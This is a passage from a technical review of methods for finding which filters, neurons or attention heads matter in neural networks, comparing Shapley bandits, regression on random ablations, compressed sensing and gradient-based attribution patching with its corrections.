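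"With certainty" would also be too strong for that handful. The error probability δ applies to one filter at one moment, so a 10% error rate across 17,216 filters allows about 1,700 wrong intervals. Limiting the chance of any error across all the filters to 10% would raise the range term to about 0.01. Removing a filter sometimes helps, so a drop can also be negative. The values therefore range from −1 to 1, and R should arguably be 2 instead of the 1 that Ghorbani and Zou used.

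The ranking may still be right. Ghorbani and Zou call the bounds pessimistic. By ordinary statistics, a filter with a score of 0.003 would have a standard error of about 0.0002 after 3,000 rounds, far smaller than the score. The best evidence for the top filters is the test on separate images, which doesn't rely on the bound. The lower part of the top 100 has no working guarantee and wasn't tested.

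### Later algorithms for the top k

*Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) treats finding the k highest Shapley values as a general problem, where the players can be filters, input features or anything else that contributes to a joint result. Its algorithm has a fixed budget, and at each step it multiplies each player's distance from the estimated cutoff by that player's sample count, then tests the player with the smallest product. Players near the cutoff get most of the samples, but the algorithm also tests players it has rarely sampled.

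*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Tsepenekas and colleagues, 2024) deals with the fixed-confidence version for input features. It tests two players at a time, one from the current top k and one from outside it, choosing the pair whose confidence intervals overlap most. It stops when no overlap exceeds the tolerance. The intervals assume the estimates follow a normal distribution, which removes the range term that made Neuron Shapley's intervals so wide. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and the assumption is poor when there are few samples.

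The antithetic sampling that Kolpaczki and colleagues proposed in 2025 draws samples differently. The algorithm picks a size between zero and the number of players, then a random set S of that size, and measures V(S). For each player separately, it then measures V again after removing the player from S if it is in S, or adding it if it isn't. With n players, n + 1 evaluations give n marginal contributions, all relative to the same set. This has the same advantage as testing filters on the same images.

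Combined with the pair selection from *SHAP@k*, this sampling needed 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than *SHAP@k* with its usual sampling, depending on the task. With a fixed number of evaluations, the new methods performed about as well as KernelSHAP, a regression method that estimates all the Shapley values without focusing on those near the cutoff. Another general estimator outperformed the new methods on the tasks where each player was a feature and the result was a model's overall accuracy.

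All ten tasks had between 10 and 20 players, so they are weak evidence for how the method would handle thousands of filters. In Inception-v3, a random set of random size would leave a working network only about one time in 11. Most sets would therefore use one evaluation and produce only zeros, while each working set would take 17,217 evaluations unless the algorithm skipped some filters. Within a working set, every filter would at least be tested in the same damaged network, unlike in Neuron Shapley's random orders.

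### Choosing which filters to freeze

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the same search to preserve what a network has already learned. In continual learning, one network is trained on a series of tasks, and each new task tends to overwrite what the network learned before. After each task, they rank the filters of ResNet-18, another convolutional network, with Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm and freeze a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones. The network can still use the frozen filters for later tasks, but training no longer changes them.

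Their timings show the effect of each way of saving runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that they split into ten tasks, ranking the filters after a task took 5.2 minutes with plain sampling. The accuracy floor reduced this to 2.6 minutes, and adding the bandit reduced it to 1.3. Final accuracy hardly changed, from 54.92% to 54.84% and then 54.70%. Each step halved the time, which is useful but much less than the roughly tenfold reduction that Ghorbani and Zou reported for each. The scores also became less stable, and their standard deviation across runs rose from 0.008 to 0.018.

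These results are better evidence about speed than about whether Shapley values pick the right filters. When the network knew which task each image came from, the method reached 79.8% on CIFAR-100, against 64.0% for an earlier method that also reserves part of the network for each task. But the two methods differ in more than the ranking, and Vahedifar and colleagues don't test a simpler ranking, such as leave-one-out effects, within their procedure. Their figures for forgetting are also hard to reconcile. They report almost none on CIFAR-100 when the network must choose among all the classes seen so far, yet accuracy on the first task falls from 90.0% to 33.5% by the end. Some of that fall is unavoidable because the network has 100 classes to choose from instead of 10, but the fall still doesn't fit a forgetting score close to zero.

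### The objection from path interventions

Ahmad and colleagues, whose method for image classifiers cuts a unit's outgoing connections, object that Neuron Shapley's bandit search takes a lot of computation and often performs suboptimally. The first objection is fair, since the search took 21 hours on 100 machines. They support the second only by citing a textbook on bandits, and they did not run Neuron Shapley themselves.

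Their alternative algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For one class, it cuts the connection from each unit in the second-to-last layer to that class's logit, one unit at a time, and records how the logit changes on images of the class. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average change differs from zero at the 5% level. A unit is critical if cutting its connection significantly lowers the logit. In the layer before, the algorithm tests each unit by cutting only its connections to critical units, all at once. It repeats this until it reaches the input.

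This needs about one run per unit per image, with no random sets or repeated rounds. With 100 images of one ImageNet class and a single graphics card, it took 35 minutes for ResNet-18 and almost three hours for ResNet-50, a deeper version. Neuron Shapley took far longer, at 2,100 machine-hours, although the hardware and networks differ and the shorter times cover only one class. At the same speed, all 1,000 classes would take 24 days for ResNet-18.

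The method saves time by testing each unit alone in the intact network instead of using random orders, so it will miss two filters that back each other up. It can also miss an early filter that works through a later unit that failed the test. Because the t-test measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large, a tiny effect will pass if it barely varies from image to image. About one in 20 units with no average effect will also pass by chance.

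Ahmad and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that they find the right units. First, they weakened the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, and between 98% and 100% of the units they identified appeared in all 1,000 runs. This shows that the list depends little on the strength of the intervention, but not that the units on it matter most. They tested that more directly by silencing critical units in four networks trained on ImageNet. Average accuracy on ten classes fell drastically before they had silenced the top 20% of the critical units in each layer. Silencing half of the critical units removed at most 3.8% of a network's units.

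That is good evidence that the list contains important units, but there is no random control, and Inception-v3 breaks after losing about 10% of its filters at random. The paper's other comparisons are with methods that highlight pixels. Its explanations were more stable than theirs when noise was added to the image, and about equally faithful to the model on ImageNet. It is still unknown whether path interventions find more important filters than Neuron Shapley. Running both on the same network and removing the same number of filters from each list could answer this.

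## Scoring every unit at once from random ablations

Neuron Shapley and path interventions both change one filter, or one filter's connections, at a time. Shah and colleagues instead repeatedly ablate hundreds or thousands of units together and use regression to work out how much each unit contributed. They call the method COAR, for component attribution via regression. It draws every set of units at random, so earlier results never affect which units it ablates next.

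COAR scores the units for one input at a time. For a given photograph, it picks a random set containing a fixed fraction α of the units, sets their weights to zero, runs the photograph through the network and records the margin. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. After many such runs, COAR fits the linear model described earlier, in which the margin is a constant plus the sum of the scores of the intact units.

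Shah and colleagues tested COAR on two residual networks and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and dataset | Units | Ablated in each run | Runs per image | Runs that ablate a given unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 | 5,000 |
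| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 | 10,000 |

Every photograph can go through the same damaged network, but each needs its own run, so scoring ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set takes 5 billion image runs. That is more than ten times the number calculated earlier for an exhaustive leave-one-out search of Inception-v3.

### What each run contributes

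In COAR every filter is either on or off in every run, so each run counts toward every filter's score. A filter's score is roughly the average margin over the runs that kept it minus the average over the runs that ablated it. For ResNet-50, each score compares about 95,000 runs with the filter on to about 5,000 with it off. Ablating each filter 5,000 times on its own would take 114 million runs.

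That comparison makes COAR look better than it is when the question concerns a single photograph. The network is deterministic, so one run per filter gives that filter's exact leave-one-out effect, and measuring all 22,720 effects takes less than a quarter of COAR's 100,000 runs. COAR needs thousands of ablations per filter because each run also ablates about 1,135 others, whose effects add noise. The additional runs estimate a different quantity, the filter's average effect when 5% of the network is missing.

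Sharing runs does save computation when single measurements are already noisy, for example because each run uses a new image. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic also adds some noise. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) repeated the same low-precision interventions on small language models with a different batch size, and the results differed by up to 0.5 logits, which is larger than many single-unit effects.

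### How well the scores predict

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of units and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. They computed the correlation for each photograph and averaged across photographs. They tested leave-one-out effects the same way, along with gradient-times-parameter, which approximates those effects, and two other gradient methods, neuron conductance and internal influence.

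COAR's average correlation was 0.65 on ResNet-50 with 5% of filters ablated, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out effects, the best alternative. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations on all three networks. COAR reached 0.74 on ResNet-18 with 10% of filters ablated.

The test favours COAR because the new sets are drawn the same way as the sets used for fitting. If each test had ablated a single filter, leave-one-out effects would have been exactly right. But the result is good evidence that the effect of ablating a thousand filters together is not the sum of their leave-one-out effects.

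Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in the margin that the scores account for, about 42% on ResNet-50 and 55% on ResNet-18. The rest could be due to too few runs or to effects that don't add. A rough calculation separates the two. Let r be the share that the best possible linear model would explain, N the number of units and m the number of runs. For ordinary least squares, the squared correlation on new ablations should be about

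r² / ( r + (1 − r) · N/(m − N) ).

Solving for r gives 0.57 on ResNet-18 and 0.53 on ResNet-50. Unlimited runs would then raise the correlation from 0.74 to only 0.75 on ResNet-18, and from 0.65 to 0.73 on ResNet-50. Most of the error comes from the linear form of the model.

The formula fits what Shah and colleagues found when they used fewer runs. Using a fifth as many runs on ResNet-18 lowered the correlation by 0.05, and the formula predicts 0.06. COAR still beat leave-one-out effects with a tenth of the runs on ResNet-18 and a fifth on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 result is stronger evidence for COAR because it used 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than leave-one-out needs.

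Least squares alone cannot determine 22,720 scores from 20,000 runs. Shah and colleagues write the fit as plain least squares, but their solver, fast-l1, is designed for regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Such a penalty presumably determined which of the many equally well-fitting sets of scores they obtained.

Accuracy varied between models, with a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-2 on simple stories and 0.66 for Phi-2, a larger language model, on yes-or-no questions. Both tests ablated 2.5% of components, the same fraction as in fitting.

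### What the ablation fraction changes

What a score measures depends on the ablation fraction. As in the earlier three-unit network, a very small fraction gives scores close to the leave-one-out effects, and a larger one gives backup units more credit.

Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores for ResNet-50 with 5% of units ablated and another with 10%, and each set predicted best when the test ablated a similar fraction. For the ResNet-18 scores, fitted at 10%, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when the test ablated 12.5% of filters, and to 0.68 at 15%.

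Ablating a larger fraction of units in each run means each unit is ablated more often for the same number of runs, but it can leave a network that no longer resembles the original. Ablating 15% of units badly damaged the residual networks but not the vision transformer. Shah and colleagues chose their fractions by checking that the ablated networks still classified reasonably well and that their outputs still tracked those of the intact networks.

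*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a similar compromise for attention heads. The first pass used 256 runs that each silenced 32 heads. The second pass silenced only eight heads per run to reduce the side effects of silencing many at once, so it needed four times as many runs (1,024) to silence the average head equally often.

Another option is to weaken units instead of removing them. When Shah and colleagues halved the activity of the chosen filters in ResNet-18, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%. The resulting scores also predicted the effect of setting filters to zero.

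### Why adding up separate effects can work

A network's output under random ablations can be written as an average, plus a separate effect for each unit, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on. If every unit is ablated independently with probability α, a unit with average effect w adds

α(1 − α) · w²

to the variance of the output, while a pair with interaction I adds

α²(1 − α)² · I².

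At α = 5%, a pair's interaction contributes about 1/21 as much to the variance as a single effect of the same size, compared with a quarter as much at 50%. A linear model therefore works best when ablations are sparse. Measuring logits instead of probabilities also helps. But ResNet-50 has 258 million pairs of filters, so even very small interactions can add up to a large part of the variance.

Yavuz measured interactions directly by choosing 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 subsets. When a small language model answered two-option questions about capital cities, the sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 99% of the variation between subsets. For questions that required two facts, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, Yavuz patched in activity from the question about the first fact alone. On three models, a rescaled sum explained 84%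 to 90% of the variation, and the combined effects were typically about 80% of what simple addition predicted. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had interactions above the threshold set for noise and small effects, so the shortfall probably comes from many weak interactions.

Neurons can substitute for one another even when their effects are nearly additive. Patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. The answer changes once the total effect passes a threshold, and more than one subset can have a large enough effect.

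True backups are harder for a linear model to detect. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their effects in the intact network, which would tend to miss dormant ones. Gong and colleagues found backups in the name task by comparing each head's effect before and after they ablated the main heads. When they used only the effect after ablation, they correctly ranked 76% of the pairs of backup and non-backup heads, down from 94%. The difference between the two effects is an interaction, and COAR has no term for it.

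COAR's predictions are also likely to be worse for sets of units chosen deliberately. When 5% of units are ablated at random, a given filter and its backup are removed together in only about one run in 400, but someone who removes all the filters that detect stripes is much more likely to remove both.

### Hundreds of runs instead of thousands

If only a few units matter, far fewer runs may be enough. Compressed sensing is a theory of how to recover a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a few combined measurements. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to attention heads. When k of N units have effects and their effects add together, the number of runs needed grows as k · log(N/k). For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 times an unknown constant. The regression uses the Lasso, which adds a penalty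 proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets most of them to zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 48.4 points. Testing all 1,024 heads one at a time and removing the top five lowered it by 47.9 points. However, the 48.4-point drop was larger than usual for 100 runs. The average drop over three random seeds was 40.6 points, rising to 52.4 with 300 runs. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about six points.

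The figure of 100 also excludes tuning runs. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three ablation fractions. If each trial uses new sets, tuning takes 1,800 runs, more than testing every head once. The method saves computation only if the settings carry over to other tasks or the experimenter skips most of the tuning.

Balanced sampling ablates every head about equally often. If 100 runs each ablate 2% of the heads, that means about twice per head, whereas independent random draws would miss about 13% of heads altogether. On maths, code and rhyming, balanced sampling found more damaging sets than independent draws did, without using more runs.

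Two ablations per head cannot produce a reliable ranking of all the heads. On average, 100 runs recovered half of the top two heads and a third of the top five from the single-ablation ranking. The method still caused large drops because two heads accounted for most of the damage. It would be a poor choice for a network where hundreds of filters each matter a little. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which applies the same regression to 1,152 heads with 200 runs, describes the additive model only as a heuristic for ranking.

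### Interactions and the choice of subsets

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) replace the linear model with boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. A tree can branch on one head and then on another, so it can represent their joint effect. They took three early, three middle and three late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and for each group trained the trees on 5,000 random subsets of its 96 heads. In all three groups, the heads selected by the trees preserved more accuracy on history questions than those selected by the Lasso, although the test set had only 111 questions. The training subsets removed half of the heads on average, and at that rate interactions matter much more than in COAR's experiments.

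Bair and colleagues found that their linear method lowered maths performance by 41.1 points with 300 runs, about as much as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs (41.9 points). This doesn't settle whether interactions are worth modelling, because they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original number of runs but restricted its search to three layers that contained both dominant heads.

None of these regressions uses earlier results to select its subsets. Shah and colleagues suggest that choosing subsets more carefully might reduce the number of runs, and Butler and colleagues leave adaptive designs to future work. Balanced sampling is more careful, but it also fixes every subset in advance.

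Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, do use earlier results to choose later ablations, but they don't fit a regression. To find heads whose removal improves a language model, they ablate every head alone, then test every pair and triple of the ten whose removal helps most. For a model with 672 heads this takes 837 evaluations, whereas testing every possible triple would take more than 50 million. Removing the chosen set raised that model's accuracy on new arithmetic questions from 68.0% to 74.3%, and accuracy also rose in the other 11 combinations of model and task that they report. The search will miss heads whose removal helps only in combination if they aren't among the first ten.

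Making COAR adaptive would be harder than running a bandit on single filters. If COAR ablated promising filters more often to measure them more precisely, every other filter would be tested in a network that more often lacked the promising ones, which would change the meaning of the other filters' scores. Importance sampling could correct for this if the new ablation rates stayed close to the old ones.

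## Gradient estimates, and where to spend exact interventions

The methods described so far test a unit by changing it and rerunning the network, but a gradient estimate doesn't need the rerun. The derivative of the output metric with respect to a unit's activity is the rate at which the metric would respond to a small change in that activity, and a single backward pass computes this rate for every unit. Multiplying the rate by the size of the intended change gives an estimate of the effect. Shah and colleagues found that gradient scores poorly predicted the effect of removing a twentieth of a network, but estimating the effect of changing a single unit is easier.

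### One backward pass for every unit

Suppose a filter has an activity of 3 on a zebra photograph and an average activity of 1, and the derivative of the zebra logit with respect to the filter is 0.5. The estimated effect of holding the filter at its average is then 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1. Attribution patching applies the same calculation to activation patching:

estimated effect = (activity on the contrasting input − activity on the original input) × ∂M/∂A.

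The derivative comes from the run on the original input. For a unit made up of many numbers, such as a filter's map, the estimate is the sum of the products.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that gradient estimates need two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many units the model has. Exact patching needs a forward pass for every unit. They count each neuron at each position in the text as a separate unit, so Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion units for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

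Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested the idea on an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters that each method ranked highest and silenced them one at a time. The drop in the top label's logit had a correlation of 0.92 with the filter's activity times its gradient, which is what attribution patching computes when the replacement value is zero. Activity alone had a correlation of 0.07, more evidence that active filters are not necessarily important. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered the test biased towards gradient times activity, because silencing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That objection is fair when sharing out credit for a prediction, but not when predicting leave-one-out effects. A more serious weakness is that the correlations come from different filters, because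 each method was tested on its own top ten.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient describes the network only at the current input. Two older methods average it over a series of inputs instead, usually the photograph at increasing brightness, starting from black. Let x(α) be the image at brightness α, from 0 to 1, F the output and y the activity of a unit. Internal influence is the average gradient along the way:

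∫ ∂F/∂y dα.

Internal influence doesn't account for how much the unit's activity changes, so it can have the wrong sign. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a unit's activity goes from 0 to −1 and the network outputs that activity unchanged. The output falls by 1, but the internal influence is +1 because the gradient is 1 throughout.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance to correct this. It follows the effect of each pixel xᵢ on the output through the unit:

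Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where x′ is the black image. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the photograph and for the black image. In the Inception test, the correlation with the measured drops was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. Silencing filters in order of conductance changed the top label after 3.7 filters on average, whereas silencing the top ten by internal influence changed it on only five of the 100 photographs.

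Dhamdhere and colleagues stopped at 100 photographs because their program for conductance scaled badly. Two months later, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. By the chain rule, it equals the rate at which the unit's own activity changes along the path. With n steps, conductance is approximately

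Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) × (yₖ − yₖ₋₁).

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and serves every unit.

Using more steps does not necessarily predict the effect of an intervention better. In a small network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues selected the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their values on a black image. They reset these neurons to those values and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 458 for conductance and 457 for a single gradient times the change in activity. In the second, it was 256 and 255. Conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps and the single gradient took 14, although better batching would have narrowed the gap. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the result may not hold elsewhere, because a single gradient can fail badly where the network's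 response flattens out.

Conductance also measures something different from ablation. All the units change together as the photograph brightens, so a unit's score depends on the other units' values at each step. To measure the effect of changing one unit alone, an experimenter would have to change its value step by step while holding the rest of the input fixed, and repeat this for every unit.

### A unit with a large effect and no gradient

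Let a unit with activity a affect the output through

f(a) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a).

The output equals the unit's activation a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Changing a from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the function is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is 0 × (0 − 2) = 0. A search that ranked units by their gradient estimates would put this unit last.

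This effect, called saturation, occurs in real classifiers. In *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, an Inception network labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.99996. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and summing the results gave 0.00005. The probability had levelled off at about a fifth of the photograph's normal brightness, so small changes near full brightness hardly affected it.

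One remedy is a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes by adding half the second derivative times the square of the change in a. For a smooth function such as a², the corrected estimate is exact. Moving a from 1 to 3 raises a² by 8, of which the gradient predicts 4 and the correction adds the other 4. For f, however, the second derivative at a = 2 is also 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0, because nothing measured at a = 2 can show that f bends at a = 1.

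Taking the change in smaller steps does detect the bend. Five equal steps of −0.4 start at 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The gradient is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two, so the estimate is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The estimate misses 0.2 of the change because it applies the zero gradient at 1.2 to the whole step from 1.2 to 0.8, although the function bends partway through that step.

### What attribution patching misses

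Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic study of attribution patching, on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it as a filter, estimating every unit's effect and then patching units exactly, starting with the largest estimates. An overestimate wastes only one run, because the exact patch exposes it, but a unit whose effect is underestimated may never be patched. They therefore judged methods by how much computation each needed to find the units with the largest true effects, and they identified two kinds of unit that attribution patching tends to miss.

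The first kind is saturated. An attention head uses a softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier position in the text. If nearly all the weight is on one position, the softmax is flat there, and the gradient misses the effect of a change large enough to move the weight elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched values and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every head takes less computation than two forward passes.

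Units of the second kind have direct and indirect effects that almost cancel. Suppose patching a unit raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through one later layer, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. To catch such units, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a model with 36 layers, this would raise the unit's score from 0.01 to about 0.04. That is still too low, but it may rank the unit high enough to be tested exactly.

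Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP*. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, and the fixes improved on it. The second fix helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often does not occur on others, so they recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. They also expect gradients to work better for small units, such as neurons and heads, than for whole layers, because the network is more likely to respond nonlinearly to a larger change.

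Some important units could still be missing from the top of the list, so Kramár and colleagues added a check. They set aside the units with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any effect the gradient missed. The limit has to hold for every remaining unit, so the unit with the weakest evidence determines it. Patching more random subsets lowers the limit.

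This method uses the random ablation design from the previous section to rule out large effects instead of scoring every unit, and it has the same difficulty with backups.

### A check on a 70-billion-parameter model

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested gradient estimates on a larger model in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* They asked whether the heads that resemble human brain activity are the ones a model needs to complete abstract patterns. For most of their 17 models, they ranked heads by attribution patching to save computation. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads, they also patched each head exactly and compared the two sets of scores.

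The ordinary correlation was 0.983, but the rank correlation was 0.60. A few heads with large effects largely determine the ordinary correlation, and the gradient estimated those effects well. The rank correlation counts every head equally, including thousands with effects close to zero, where a tiny error can move a head hundreds of places. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150.

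This is a strong result for anyone who wants a short list, because the gradient estimates identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. Exact tests on a somewhat longer list would probably have recovered the other one. Pinier and colleagues point out that the complete rankings are not interchangeable, and they checked only one model on one task.

### Correcting the estimate with curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the main source of the gradient's error. If δ is the change in a unit's activity and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activity, then

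true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the second-order correction from the example above, extended to units made of many numbers. If the network's response is smooth, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of the change.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature in the path from a unit to the output comes from the rest of the network, not from the unit's own activation function. The curvature of the whole path was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Earlier fixes had concentrated on nonlinearity close to the unit, such as a neuron's activation function, but a correction based on that function gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

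They compute the full term with a Hessian-vector product, which takes two backward passes and avoids writing out the Hessian. For large changes, they divide the change into steps and apply the correction at each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
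|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well for the name task in two of the three models. In Pythia, the changes in activity were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

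The factual results are puzzling. Zhang and Wang also tried adding up gradients along ten small steps for each head separately. With enough steps, that sum must equal the true effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On Gemma 2 2B, it gave an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. The two methods follow the same path and agreed with each other, but not with the measured effect. The response may have jumps too sharp for either method to catch. More likely, the estimates and the exact measurements described slightly different changes, in which case correcting for curvature would not close the gap.

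On the name task, exact patching ranked one GPT-2 head 7th, with an effect of 0.77, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, with an estimated effect of 0.17. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Agreement with the exact ranking across all 144 heads hardly changed, so the correction helped only a few badly underrated heads near the top.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. They screen all units with attribution patching, flag the doubtful ones and fix those. The flag is a reliability score,

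R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|),

which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. For the underrated head in GPT-2 it was 1.32. Zhang and Wang suggest a threshold of between 0.1 and 0.3.

On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those flags were correct. The score was much more accurate after excluding the quarter of units with the smallest changes or the smallest effects, which researchers are least likely to care about.

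On the name task in GPT-2, fixing only the flagged heads gave 97% of the benefit of fixing all of them with 28% of the computation. That 28% apparently excludes the computation used for flagging. The score R already contains the term that the correction adds, so once R has been computed for a unit, correcting that unit takes no extra computation. Flagging saves computation only if the fix takes more than the flagging does, as five steps or an exact measurement would.

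The correction also seems unlikely to save work over exact patching. Measuring a unit exactly takes one forward pass, but correcting its estimate takes a forward pass and two backward passes, so the correction can only save work if many units share those passes. Zhang and Wang write in an appendix that the units do share them, because the method computes one product for all units at once and reads off each unit's part. But each part then includes interactions with the other units, which are absent when only one unit is patched. If the output is the product of the changes in two units, patching either one alone does nothing, yet the shared calculation gives each a correction of ½.

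A later comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports this concern. Correcting 256 neurons one at a time in a layer of Gemma 2 9B took them about 19 seconds. They got less error on all three of their tasks by measuring neurons exactly for 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, starting with those that had the largest estimates. On another model, a single Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

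Another problem is that, in most image classifiers, a single curvature correction to a logit difference adds nothing. Networks such as Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 are built from linear operations and functions with sharp bends, like f in the example above. Between bends, each logit is a straight-line function of a filter's activity, so its second derivative is zero. Taking several steps would still help, but only because the gradient changes at each bend.

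### Letting exact measurements correct the rest

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, called Guided-AP, in October 2026. Measuring a unit's effect exactly also shows the error in its gradient estimate. If the errors tend to be in the same direction for many units, a few measurements can correct the estimates for unmeasured units.

On a single prompt, the method makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It first ranks the layer's neurons by the size of their estimated effects and divides the ranking into eight equal groups. It then measures eight random neurons from each group, 64 in all, as a pilot sample, and adds the median error in that sample to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. With the remaining 192 measurements, it measures the neurons with the largest estimates. Exact values replace the estimates for all 256 measured neurons.

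Zhang and colleagues' main baseline, verify-more, uses the same running time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower than verify-more's on the name task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. Guided-AP did better on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. The reductions were 11% to 24% on a model with 14 billion parameters and 14% to 18% on one with 32 billion, where the name task had only ten prompts.

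The pilot has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues based the correction on the errors of the neurons with the largest estimates, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two of Gemma's three tasks. Part of the advantage depends on numerical precision. When they recomputed the reference effects with a more precise output layer, the error reductions on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%.

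The improvement concerns small effects. Attribution patching alone had a total error of only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect in this experiment, and both Guided-AP and the baseline found the ten most important neurons almost every time. The correction therefore doesn't help someone who wants only a short list, but it is useful for someone who needs accurate values for thousands of neurons, for example to add them up.

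How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error on the name task below 1%, the baseline needed 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer, compared with 2.1 seconds for Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, the baseline needed only 32 measurements and was faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

### Learning a unit's usual error

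The second version of Guided-AP corrects gradient estimates using errors measured on other prompts, since the gradient often makes similar errors for the same unit on different prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts and computed the average error for each measured head. They then added this average error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, without making any exact measurements on those prompts.

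On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% on Qwen3 8B and 79% on Qwen2.5 7B compared with uncorrected attribution patching, which is an easier baseline than verify-more. The calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so a small group of heads must have caused most of the error.

On the other tasks, the correction did not reliably help with subject–verb agreement or with the name task in Qwen3, and it increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to their calibration, which measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large. A head's errors on those prompts were not typical of its errors overall. A correction reduces the error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error.

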